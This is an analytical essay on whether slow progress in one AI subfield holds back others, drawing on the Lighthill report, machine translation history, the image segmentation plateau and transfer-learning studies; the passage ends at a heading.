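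Lighthill thought that all of AI had disappointed its early enthusiasts, but that automation and brain modelling had respectable achievements and good prospects. He expected robot building to keep failing, lose prestige and then lose funding, though he made no detailed recommendations about budgets. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) similarly describes Lighthill as valuing AI as a tool for industry and science but largely dismissing "pure" AI research.

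Machine translation had a small part in Lighthill's case. He called it the most notorious disappointment in the field and cited the American review as proof, using a verdict on one subfield, reached six years earlier in another country, as evidence about AI in general. His objections to robot building, however, rested mostly on how robots had performed. For example, programs needed a great deal of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart against a plain background.

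Lighthill had supported work on automation and brain modelling, but according to a later introduction to the *Lighthill Report*, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the research council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only in September 1982. The loss of confidence in AI as a whole is evidence that failure in one area can harm others. But the introduction gives no budgets, and it is unclear how much money automation and brain modelling lost.

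It is also uncertain how much of the loss was due to slow progress. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) treats the affair as a controversy over how research relates to practical applications. Agar also notes that Lighthill received strong guidance about what his sponsors expected him to find. The sponsors may have been looking for a reason to avoid a large bill. If so, they used slow progress in robotics to justify a decision that had other causes.

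Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex whose reply accompanied the survey, rejected Lighthill's division of the field. He argued that the middle category was basic research, with aims of its own, and that automation and brain modelling could hardly flourish without it. If he was right, cutting the basic research would have hurt automation and brain modelling a second time, because they depended on it, even if their own grants were safe.

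Funding cuts of this kind should slow only the research that the budget covers. When British confidence in AI was falling, the Japanese government had recently announced a £40 million programme to automate factory assembly. If a subfield slows down in one country but not in others, the cause is more likely to be funding than a limit in the technology.

### Finding a way round

A problem that seems to depend on another can sometimes be solved without it. In 1964, Victor Yngve, who headed MIT's translation project, wrote that machine translation had run into a "semantic barrier" and would be adequate only when machines could understand what they were translating. Around 1990, however, IBM researchers built a translation system from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. It estimated how likely each English word was to correspond to each French word, and how word order tended to change,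 without a parser or any explicit account of meaning. People still disagree about whether today's translation systems understand anything, but their designers did not have to solve understanding as a separate problem first.

Parsing lost its central place more gradually. To parse "I saw the man with the telescope", a program has to determine who has the telescope, and for decades most researchers assumed that a program had to do this before it could interpret a sentence. *How Important is Syntactic Parsing Accuracy?* still described parsing as "a key step" in 2017.

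Goran Glavaš and Ivan Vulić tested that assumption in a 2021 paper, *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?* They started with language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text. They gave some of these models extra training on sentences that linguists had parsed by hand, then trained the models on tests of language understanding and compared the results. The extra training made little difference, and its effect was inconsistent across tests.

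Language models may still need grammar. Other researchers have reconstructed much of a sentence's grammatical structure from the internal activity of such models, so the models may pick up syntax while learning to predict words. But language systems no longer need a separate parser, so they no longer depend on progress in parser research. Forecasters who confuse a stalled subfield with an unnecessary skill will misjudge which tasks will be delayed.

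Speech recognition went through a similar change. In the 1970s, many systems tried to divide a recording into phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, before looking for words. This is hard because speakers run sounds together. The "k" in "key" differs from the "k" in "coo", and there is often no clear boundary between one sound and the next. In 1972, Lighthill reported that machines could recognise speech only within a very small vocabulary.

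Statistical systems, which IBM and Carnegie Mellon University pioneered in the 1970s, scored whole sequences of words against the sound instead of dividing the recording in advance. The best overall match determined the boundaries. These systems still used dictionaries that spelled out each word in phonemes. In 2014, Baidu's Deep Speech converted sound directly to letters, without using phonemes.

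Deep Speech used a training method that considers every way to line up the letters with the sound. If a letter can last for several short slices of sound and some slices can be blank, there are 28 ways to line up "cat" with five slices. The method adds up the probabilities of all 28, so nobody has to mark where the "c" ends. The system never has to explicitly divide the sound into letters, which had once looked like the necessary first step.

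Some workarounds for a stalled task are much less complete. When robots struggled to coordinate hand and eye around 1970, researchers continued to study robot reasoning by typing in the positions of the blocks. Winograd's program was given its blocks world in this way, and Lighthill remarked that it had succeeded far beyond anything in the "unrewarding world of eye-hand machines". Research on reasoning advanced while vision research stalled, but only because people supplied the information that a vision system would have provided. Such a program could not have cleared a real table. Progress on a benchmark that assumes a missing ability is evidence about the benchmark task, but it doesn't show whether a working product still needs that ability.

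### When researchers leave

A stall can also help other subfields, because frustrated researchers take their skills elsewhere. Hutchins writes that two members of ALPAC, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation but gave it up after becoming disillusioned with its progress. The committee then recommended spending on computational linguistics.

ALPAC thought linguistics had already gained from the work on machine translation, and called this by far the most important outcome of that work. Linguists had believed that most ordinary sentences had only one grammatical structure, until computer parsers found many readings that people overlook. One of those parsers, which bore Oettinger's name, was the basis for a computer analysis of the nuclear test ban treaty. Translation research had also led to advances in programming.

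The committee had a reason to look for benefits, since it was trying to protect computational linguistics from the cuts. It concedes in its own appendix that the most dramatic changes in linguistics came from Noam Chomsky and others who thought like him, whose work had little direct connection to computers. Hutchins comments that the committee's claim about translation's influence "would certainly be disputed today".

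Even if the claim is right, the stall may not have helped, because useful tools and ideas can also spread from a subfield that is doing well. Showing that departures helped would require finding researchers who moved after progress stopped, and a neighbouring subfield that then advanced faster than before.

The effect might also be too small to measure. Suppose a stalled subfield and a second subfield have 100 researchers each, and half of the researchers in the stalled subfield move to the second. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the second subfield speeds up by 50%. If progress grows with the square root of that number, because people duplicate each other's work, it speeds up by 22%. But if the 50 researchers spread out evenly over ten subfields of 100 people, each speeds up by 5% at most. Differences that small would be indistinguishable from ordinary errors in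 benchmark scores.

### What each route would leave in the data

A slowdown in one subfield can affect others in several ways at once. After machine translation disappointed its sponsors in the 1960s, some language researchers lost money while related work gained people and ideas. If two such opposing effects were equally strong, the correlation between the subfields' rates of progress would be close to zero, as it would be if the subfields were unconnected. Records of who paid for the work, who moved and what methods they used are therefore as important as the scores.

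The table shows what to expect in subfield B after subfield A stalls. The sign is that of the correlation between their yearly rates of progress, so a positive sign means that B tends to slow down too. The delays are rough estimates because most are based on one or two historical cases.

| Route | Expected sign | Expected delay | What else would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B uses A's output | Positive, and only from A to B | Often years, until A's errors are most of what is left | B improves at once when people supply perfect answers for A |
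| A and B share a method | Positive, in either direction | Short for a common limit; one to five years for a new technique to spread | Unrelated tasks that use the method slow down too, and those that use another method don't |
| A and B share money, staff or computing | Positive | From the next budget to several years | B slows only where the same funder pays |
| B finds a way round A | Near zero, even if it was positive before | None after the change of method | B's best systems no longer contain a separate component for A |
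| Researchers move from A to B | Negative | Perhaps one to several years, while they retrain | Former A researchers appear in B, and A has few new entries |

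## Did the plateau in image segmentation spread?

Image segmentation seems foundational, and on some of its best-known benchmarks the best score barely improved for years. If a stall in a foundational task holds other tasks back, object detection, depth estimation and other work on images should have slowed at the same time or soon afterwards. The benchmark records are good enough for a rough check, although some show more progress than their reputation suggests.

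### How flat was the record?

In PASCAL VOC 2012, a classic segmentation benchmark, a system labels every pixel as background or one of 20 kinds of object, such as a bus, a cat or a chair. *VPNeXt* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a new system of the same name, recounts the benchmark's history. Methods reached an mIoU of about 89% in 2018 and 2019. After that, stronger methods usually added less than half a point, until SegNeXt reached 90.6% in 2022. No method beat SegNeXt until VPNeXt scored 92.2% in 2025.

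Tang and colleagues have an interest in making the plateau look hard to break, and their account doesn't quite fit the leaderboard they print. They put VPNeXt's lead over SegNeXt at nearly two points, but it is 1.6. The leaderboard also lists NAS-FPN at 90.5%, with the next entry below it at 89.0%. Whichever of NAS-FPN and SegNeXt came first must have beaten the previous best by about 1.5 points, almost as much as VPNeXt did.

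The VOC average also mixes nearly saturated categories with ones that had plenty of room for improvement. SegNeXt already scored 98.3% on aeroplanes but only 60.4% on chairs. VPNeXt raised the chair score to 70.7%. Chairs, plants and monitors accounted for almost three quarters of its net gain over SegNeXt, but it did worse on bicycles, buses, cats and tables.

VPNeXt made its gains with two fairly modest changes. It uses a vision transformer, which usually divides a picture into 16-pixel squares. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels then becomes a grid of 32 by 32, which is too coarse to trace a chair leg. VPNeXt also takes overlapping squares, one every four pixels, and uses the resulting grid of 128 by 128 to sharpen the mask. The second change is to train the network's middle layers to relate parts of the picture to each other in the same way as its last layer. Together, the changes raised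 the score on Pascal Context, a benchmark with 59 categories, from 66.5% to 70.0%.

Meanwhile, the best score on Pascal Context rose from 60.5% in 2021 to 70.3% in 2023 in the comparison by Tang and colleagues, closing a quarter of the gap to 100%. InternImage and ViT-Adapter led in 2023, but neither is among the 15 best VOC entries. Much weaker systems are, so the developers of InternImage and ViT-Adapter probably never submitted them to VOC. Part of the VOC plateau therefore seems to be due to researchers leaving the benchmark.

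ADE20K, which has 150 categories, shows a clearer plateau. Microsoft's Swin Transformer reached 53.5% in 2021 and BEiT-3 reached 62.8% a year later, but the record barely rose after that. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on Meta's image network of the same name, lists InternImage at 62.9% and ONE-PEACE, from 2023, at 63.0%. Meta's network matched ONE-PEACE's score. A gain of 0.2 points in three years on a 2,000-image test is too small to be meaningful.

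The tie hides some improvement, however. The earlier record holders had adjusted their whole networks for segmentation. Meta's researchers trained DINOv3's main network on pictures alone, then froze it and trained only a separate component to turn its features into masks. A stricter test attaches a single simple layer to the frozen network, which leaves little room to make up for poor features. On that test, a mid-sized version of DINOv3 scored 54.9%, against 48.8% for a same-sized version of its predecessor.

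Scores also kept rising on a harder version of the task. In open-vocabulary segmentation, the user supplies the category names as text, and the system doesn't have to be trained on the benchmark's own labels. *dinov3.seg* (2026) reports 42.2% on ADE20K, up from 37.9% for CAT-Seg, a system from 2024. With 847 categories instead of 150, the score rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. Both new scores are still low, but the gains are evidence against a general failure to improve.

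### The medical stall

Medical image segmentation, in which programs outline organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans, is a better candidate for a real stall. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald et al., 2024) compared 19 configurations of old and new methods on six datasets. The baseline was nnU-Net, a 2018 program that automatically configures a standard network for each new set of scans. The paper concluded that most of the methods introduced since 2018 had failed to beat nnU-Net.

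The comparison used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two masks divided by their combined size. Two masks of 100 pixels that share 80 score 0.80, compared with 0.67 under intersection over union. On KiTS, a set of kidney scans, the original nnU-Net scored 86.0%. The four transformer-based methods in the comparison scored between 75.9% and 84.6%, though several papers had claimed such methods were superior.

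Some of the claimed progress came from unfair comparisons. U-Mamba added a new kind of layer, Mamba, to a network that also differed from the baseline in other ways. When Isensee and colleagues removed the Mamba layers and kept the rest, the network scored 86.0% on KiTS, compared with 86.2% and 86.3% for the two versions with Mamba layers. They also found that papers claiming better performance had used a median of three datasets. On one popular dataset of 30 scans, chance variation was larger than the differences between methods.

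The verdict needs some qualification. Isensee and colleagues develop nnU-Net and ran most of its rivals inside its framework. Two of the transformer methods beat the original nnU-Net on ACDC, a set of heart scans that the study recommends for benchmarking. MedNeXt, a newer design in the same broad family as the original nnU-Net, beat it on all six datasets. A larger nnU-Net scored 88.7% on KiTS, closing 19% of the original's gap to a perfect score, but it took 66 hours to train instead of nine.

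Medical segmentation therefore improved slowly, mostly through better-tuned or larger versions of an old design. Isensee and colleagues trained nearly every method from scratch on small datasets, and they acknowledge that transformers may do better once more scans are available. If a shortage of labelled scans held back medical segmentation, its slow progress is weak evidence about the segmentation of street scenes, and even weaker evidence about machine translation.

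### Did neighbouring tasks slow down?

Progress slowed in object detection, in which a system draws a box around each object and names it. The standard benchmark, COCO, uses a score called average precision, which rewards a system for finding objects, avoiding false alarms and fitting its boxes tightly. Swin scored 58.7 in 2021. According to *DINOv3*, the best score had reached 65.9 by 2023, and the DINOv3 model scored only 66.1 in 2025. The paper describes performance on benchmarks like COCO as "mostly saturated".

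Detection and ADE20K segmentation therefore rose quickly in the same period and flattened at about the same time. They also share methods, with versions of Swin, InternImage and DINOv3 near the top of both records and different components added to draw boxes or masks. This fits the shared-method route better than dependence, because detection didn't lag behind segmentation and a detector doesn't need a mask to draw a box. But both benchmarks are old, and their scores may also have flattened because there was little room left for improvement. In the *DINOv3* comparison, the best score rose from 63.7 to 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same categories as COCO but more clutter and stranger lighting, while the best COCO score hardly changed.

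Results in depth estimation are harder to reconcile with the idea that the plateau spread. Depth estimation means working out from a single picture how far away each point is. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, the average relative error fell from 11.1% in 2020 to 7.4% in 2021 and 4.4% in 2024. The error fell by 41% between 2021 and 2024, although segmentation records were flat for most of that time. DINOv3 then lowered the error only to 4.3%.

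That last step could be the start of a slowdown, but NYUv2 is a poor test of that because DINOv3's depth estimates there were already within 25% of the truth for 98% of pixels. Researchers have moved on to metric depth, where a system must give distances in metres instead of only getting the proportions right. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average over six benchmarks, 17.7% of pixels fell outside the 25% margin for UniK3D, a specialist model from 2025, and 11.8% for the paper's own model.

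Depth estimation also had a source of progress that segmentation couldn't readily supply. Depth Anything V2, the leading system of 2024, learned from computer-generated scenes, where the true distances are known exactly. Applying what it learned to photographs required a network whose features worked on both kinds of image. DINOv2 met this requirement, but the network inside SAM, Meta's well-known segmentation model, did not. This suggests that better segmentation wasn't the way to better depth estimates, since SAM would otherwise have been the natural starting point.

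The other two neighbouring subfields were progressing quickly. Image generators improved greatly in 2021 and 2022. The Fréchet inception distance, a common measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike, fell from about 18 for OpenAI's DALL·E to about 7 for Google's Imagen on captions from COCO. This is a crude measure of quality, but the improvement was also clear from looking at the pictures.

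Visual question answering systems answer questions about pictures, such as "What colour is the umbrella?" On VQA v2, then the standard test, the best accuracy rose from about 76% in 2020 to 84% in 2022, which cut errors by a third. Many of the earlier systems first ran an object detector on the picture, and later ones dropped that step. Gains in question answering are weak evidence about vision. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found some such tests mainly measured language ability.

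The table gives the best scores in these comparisons for the tasks with a usable record.

| Task and benchmark | 2021 | Best by 2023 or 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, VOC 2012 | About 89% (2018–19) | 90.6% | 92.2% |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | 53.5% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| Segmentation, Pascal Context | 60.5% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| Detection, COCO | 58.7 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | 7.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

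Progress in segmentation slowed at different times on different benchmarks. Scores on VOC were nearly flat between 2022 and 2025, but their largest recent gain came just as scores on Pascal Context and ADE20K had leveled off. A forecaster who chose VOC in 2022 would have concluded that segmentation had stalled, even though progress on ADE20K was some of the fastest in the field.

### What did segmentation depend on?

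People who call segmentation foundational usually mean that products depend on it, which doesn't make it a foundation for other research. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) calls it "foundational for multimodal AI" and lists robotics, content creation and augmented reality among its applications. These products do need masks. A photo editor, for example, can't cut a person out of the background without one.

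In research, segmentation often depended on image classification rather than the reverse. Labelling every pixel by hand is slow and expensive. ADE20K has about 20,000 training pictures, while the standard ImageNet classification set has 1.3 million, each with a single label for the whole picture. Developers of segmentation systems therefore usually started with a network already trained to classify pictures, then trained it to draw masks. Tang and colleagues note that before 2020 most of these networks had been trained on ImageNet. Later ones were trained on larger sets of labelled pictures, and some on billions of pictures from the web.

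Tang and colleagues go further and write that pretrained networks for natural scenes rely only on whole-image labels. That is no longer true, since DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images. Either way, segmentation models used features from networks pretrained on other tasks. Improvements in classification or general pretraining could therefore raise segmentation scores, but slow progress in segmentation did not make the pretrained networks any worse.

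In DINOv3, a single frozen network supplies features for detection, segmentation and depth estimation, and a separate component for each task turns them into boxes, masks or distances. If progress stalled only on the component that draws masks, detection and depth estimation would be unaffected, but a stall in the shared network could slow all three tasks.

A network might still need to pick out objects internally before it can judge their distance, even if it never produces a mask. To test this, researchers would have to train systems on one task and measure the effect on another, as the Taskonomy project did for 26 visual tasks.

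### A new task and better labels

Segmentation research picked up partly because researchers changed their goal. Meta's first Segment Anything Model (SAM), from 2023, outlined whatever a user clicked on, without naming it. SAM 2 extended this to video in 2024. SAM 3, from November 2025, accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image or follows each one through a video.

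Progress was slowing on the original task of segmenting objects from clicks, and SAM 3 would seem a minor release if judged by that task alone. Carion and colleagues tested all three generations of SAM on 37 datasets. After one click, the average overlap was 58.5% for SAM, 66.4% for SAM 2.1 and 66.1% for SAM 3. After five clicks, it was 82.1%, 84.3% and 85.1%.

The result on the new task was very different. On SA-Co/Gold, part of a benchmark that Carion and colleagues built for the task, SAM 3 scores 54.1 out of 100, while the best earlier system scored 24.6. Three people labeled each pair of picture and phrase in SA-Co/Gold. The score is the product of two numbers, one for how well a system judges whether the object is in the picture and one for how well it finds and outlines objects that are there. SAM 3 gets about 0.82 on the first and 0.66 on the second.

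People scored only an estimated 72.8 out of 100 because the phrases are often ambiguous. A "mouse" can be an animal or a computer accessory, and annotators may disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame. SAM 3's score of 54% is therefore better described as about three quarters of human performance.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from new training data, which language models helped to produce. In the first stage, an AI system proposed phrases for each picture, another drew masks, and people checked whether the masks were accurate and whether any objects were missing. Carion and colleagues then used those human decisions to train Llama 3.2, Meta's language model, to do both checks. People could concentrate on the difficult cases, and the team labelled data about twice as fast. The finished set has 52 million masks for 4 million different phrases, and another set, labelled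 without human involvement, has 1.4 billion.

In an experiment with shorter training runs, the model scored 23.7 on SA-Co/Gold when trained only on existing datasets, enriched with some misleading phrases. Adding the new human-checked data raised the score to 45.5, and adding the machine-labelled set as well raised it to 47.4, about double the original. For this task at least, a shortage of suitable examples largely explains what looked like a limit on segmentation methods.

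Language models also helped at test time. When Carion and colleagues let the tuned Llama model judge whether an object was present, SAM 3's score rose from 54.0 to 61.2. Progress had spread from language to segmentation, so someone who watched only vision research for signs of a recovery would have missed one of its main causes.

### Can general models segment images?

General-purpose models may also take over image segmentation, though in mid-2025 that looked some way off. In a study first posted that July, Ramachandran and colleagues at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) tested models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on classification, detection, segmentation, grouping, depth and surface direction. The general-purpose models trailed the best specialist models on every task.

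Most of these models could only answer in text, so the EPFL team had to turn segmentation into a series of questions. A simple algorithm first divided each picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture. For each patch, the model saw a close-up, a wider view and the whole picture, and chose a category from a list. The team then gave every pixel in the patch that category and combined the patches into a complete mask.

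On 500 pictures from COCO, GPT-4o reached an mIoU of 44.9%, against 65.5% for the specialist OneFormer. Some of that difference was due to the method, because a patch that straddles two objects can't be entirely right. With its output restricted to the same patches, OneFormer scored 60.6%. The patches therefore explain about five points of the nearly 21-point gap, and GPT-4o's own mistakes explain the rest. Perfect answers for every patch would have scored 83.4%, so the method allowed a much higher score than GPT-4o reached.

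The way the team prompted GPT-4o also affected its score. On a subset of 100 pictures, it scored 41.7% with the patch-by-patch method and 25.8% when the team marked all the regions on the picture and asked for their labels at once. A low score can therefore reflect awkward prompting as well as poor vision. Still, GPT-4o could classify whole pictures and answer questions about them fairly well while segmenting them badly, so a model evidently doesn't need to be able to produce good masks on request to do well on those tasks.

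Ramachandran and colleagues expected general models to close much of the gap once they could produce pictures and were trained directly on visual tasks. In April 2026, Gabeur and colleagues reported such a model, Vision Banana, which they made by mixing a small amount of vision data into the training of Nano Banana Pro, an image generator from Google. Vision Banana gives its answers as pictures. If the prompt asks for skateboards in pure yellow, the model produces a picture with yellow where the skateboards are, and a program converts the colours back into masks.

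On Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes with 19 categories, Vision Banana scored 69.9% and SAM 3 scored 65.2%. Both results are zero-shot, meaning neither model had trained on the benchmark's training pictures. SegMan-L, a specialist model that had trained on them, scored 84.2%. The best earlier zero-shot system in the comparison, from 2023, scored 52.0%, so the gap between zero-shot systems and SegMan-L has shrunk from 32 points to 14.

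SAM 3 still leads on SA-Co/Gold, scoring 54.1, or 61.2 with help from Llama, against 47.5 for Vision Banana. But SAM 3, unlike Vision Banana, was trained on data collected in the same way as the benchmark. Vision Banana relied on a separate Gemini model to decide whether the object was present, and scored 0.84 on that part, compared with 0.82 for SAM 3 alone. It did worse at finding and outlining the objects, scoring 0.56 to SAM 3's 0.66.

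Gabeur and colleagues argue that learning to generate pictures teaches a model to understand them, and that the tuning mostly taught Vision Banana how to format its answers. The scores are consistent with this but don't prove it. Google's models had labelled the web pictures used for tuning, so Vision Banana may have learned indirectly from conventional segmentation systems. It also differs from SAM 3 in both architecture and training data, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. In any case, image generation kept improving while the old segmentation records were flat, and then helped produce better segmentation.

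### How much can one case show?

People cite segmentation because its records went flat, so it is an unrepresentative example. Subfields that slowed briefly, or whose neighbours visibly slowed with them, might give a different impression. The evidence for the plateau on ADE20K is also only four results from 2022 to 2025, too few to calculate a meaningful correlation with any other task. All four come from a table in a paper presenting a new model.

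The slowdown in detection may be a coincidence, since any of four neighbouring tasks could have slowed. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of a flat period in those years, the chance of at least one going flat would be 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. The networks that detection and segmentation share are better evidence of a link than the timing.

The records also can't show what would have happened without the plateau. Depth estimation improved quickly, but it might otherwise have improved even faster. And if something does depend on segmentation, the effect could take years to appear, as with the robot that clears a table, so the plateau may still hold back some products.

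Segmentation is hard to use as a test mainly because it probably never stalled in the way the test requires. Some of the best competitors stopped entering VOC, and on ADE20K newer systems did better under harder conditions. Only medical segmentation came close to stalling, and even there some methods made modest gains.

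## Does getting better at one task make a system better at others?

Experiments can show whether better segmentation would have helped depth estimation, which benchmark records can't. Researchers train a system on one task, test it on another, and compare it with a system that never had the extra training. They call any improvement transfer.

### A map of 26 visual tasks

In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) measured how much learning one image task helps with another, across 26 tasks such as finding edges, estimating depth and recognising the type of room. They built a dataset of 4 million indoor images from about 600 buildings so that every image would have an answer for every task. Otherwise, one task might look more helpful than another only because its images were better. The main experiments used roughly 150,000 of the images.

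The researchers first trained a separate network for each task. Each network had an encoder, which turns a picture into numerical features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an answer. The encoders all had the same design.

They then froze each encoder and trained a small "reader" to predict the answer to a different task from its features. For example, they trained a reader to predict surface normals (the direction each surface faces) from the depth network's features, to test whether depth estimation helps with that task. Each reader had two layers and trained on at most 16,000 pictures, compared with 120,000 for the original networks. As with the single layer in the stricter DINOv3 test, a reader this small couldn't make up for poor features. Some readers combined features from several encoders. The team trained about 3,000 readers, which took 47,886 hours (five and a half years)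 of processor time. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes later methods that compare networks' features directly instead of training readers, which takes far less computation.

The third step put the results on a common scale, since an error in depth isn't comparable with an error in a surface's direction. For each target task, Zamir and colleagues counted how often one source beat another on the test pictures. If edge features beat colour features on 80% of pictures, the ratio is 80/20, or 4. They collected these ratios in a matrix and used its principal eigenvector to give each source a score, with the scores adding up to 1. With only these two sources, the scores would be 0.8 and 0.2. The scores are relative, so the best source for a task might still be a poor one.

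Finally, a program chose which tasks to train fully within a limited labelling budget by finding the set of source tasks with the highest total score across all target tasks. For one set of ten tasks, its plan needed about two thirds less labelled data than training all ten fully and performed almost as well. Plans that assigned source tasks at random did much worse.

Some of the transfer was stronger in one direction than the other. Training on surface normals helped with depth more than training on depth helped with normals, even though a program can calculate normals from a depth map with simple calculus. Forecasters therefore can't tell which of two tasks will help the other just from how their outputs are related.

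Zamir and colleagues also tested chains, in which one task feeds a second, which feeds a third. In almost all cases, the chain did no better than going straight from the first task to the third. If vision had to proceed in stages, the middle step should have helped.

The list of tasks includes three versions of segmentation. The first groups pixels that look alike, the second also takes account of depth and surface direction, and the third labels the pixels of 17 kinds of object. All three were used both as sources and as targets. One of the better sources for the second version was reshading, which predicts how a scene would look if the only light were at the camera. A network can therefore learn features useful for segmentation without being trained to segment. When the team grouped tasks by which other tasks they helped, 2D, 3D and semantic tasks formed separate clusters. The three versions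 of segmentation probably belong in different clusters, so a claim that segmentation is foundational needs to specify the version.

Each of the experiment's 26 networks had learned its task directly from labelled pictures before any transfer took place, so none had to wait for progress on another task. Transfer mainly saved labels. When the team applied its method to tasks left out of the plan, the readers often beat fully trained networks on around 40% of pictures, with 50% being a tie. If one of the source tasks had been unavailable, the others would have needed more labels but could still have been learned. The results come from indoor scenes and 2018 networks, although changing the networks' design and size hardly altered the map.

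### Do better ImageNet models help elsewhere?

Many vision researchers long assumed that networks that did better on ImageNet would also do better on other visual tasks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other image datasets, including food, cars, pets and textures, in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 when each trained network was frozen and a simple classifier was fitted to its features. It was 0.96 when the whole network was trained further on the new pictures, and 0.55 when a network of the same design was trained on them from a random start.

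The last test is closest to how progress spreads between subfields, since researchers often borrow a design and train it on their own data. The overall correlation was 0.55, but it was 0.86 on the five larger datasets and only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training examples. The 0.29 could easily be due to chance.

Even the 0.99 correlation depended on training all the networks with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues used the versions that developers had released, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. Some of the released networks had been trained with techniques that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point but made the features much worse for other tasks. The harm was about as large as the difference between the best and worst networks in the study, so a network could score higher on ImageNet and still have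 worse features for other tasks.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested 19 networks on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The table covers networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The last column shows the slope of the fitted line, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Predicted gain from 10 more ImageNet points |
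|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 1.1 points |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins under a microscope | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Skin cancer has the highest correlation but one of the smaller predicted gains. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, and forecasters usually need to know the steepness.

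Both studies can be right because they used different kinds of images. The first used 12 datasets of images from the web, which is also where ImageNet's came from, while the second used six datasets from sources such as microscopes, satellites and eye clinics. Fang and colleagues reproduced the earlier result on one of the web datasets, so a mistake in their methods is unlikely to explain the difference. They also found that the number of categories, the size of the datasets and the size of the networks didn't explain it. Part of the difference is statistical, because the first study averaged each network's results over all 12 datasets before calculating the correlation, which cancels out the quirks of individual datasets. The second study analyzed each dataset separately.

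Saturation explains the lack of improvement on satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored at least 98.5%. It doesn't explain the lack of improvement on eye disease, where higher scores were still possible. The winner of a public competition scored 0.936, while the best entry by Fang and colleagues scored 0.896. Their entry already used more training data and altered the pictures in more ways, changes that had improved the results when newer designs had not.

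The link between ImageNet and the other tasks may also have weakened over time. The upward trend is much clearer when the older, weaker networks are included, but on four of the six datasets, designs newer than VGG, a 2014 network, brought little or no progress. Fang and colleagues suggest that early innovations may have spread more widely than later ones. A forecaster who measured the link using early networks would have overestimated how much later networks would improve results on the other tasks.

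Broader training data sometimes helped where better designs did not. A large version of CLIP, trained on varied pictures from the web, beat all the networks in the main experiment on four of the six datasets. Vision Banana, the image generator that learned to draw masks, is a more recent system that builds on broad earlier training.

### Does mathematics training carry over?

Mathematics is a convenient subject for training language models because a program can check the answers. Developers mainly use it in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it tries the problems itself and gets a reward for correct answers.

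Several of the studies below use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write the right ones. But if all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This makes it hard to teach a skill that the model never gets right by itself.

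Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at more than 20 publicly available models trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. But the models differed in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and another was trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage scores.

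| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Health questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
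| Detecting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained copies improved by similar amounts in mathematics, but the fine-tuned copy became worse at coding and much worse at following instructions. This may be because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts and so changes it less. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the original model would have ranked 14 words or word fragments differently in the reinforcement-trained copy's answer, compared with 158 in the fine-tuned copy's answer. The 158 included a "Hmm" and several repetitions of "Wait", because the fine-tuned copy was treating the email like a mathematics problem.

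Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For non-mathematical reasoning, they report a ratio of 79.6% after reinforcement learning and 68.6% after fine-tuning. These figures overstate how general the transfer was. The planning score started at only 10.7%, so its rise counts as a gain of more than 500% and dominates the average of the four tests. Without planning, the published scores give a ratio of about 15% for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for fine-tuning.

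### Was fine-tuning really the problem?

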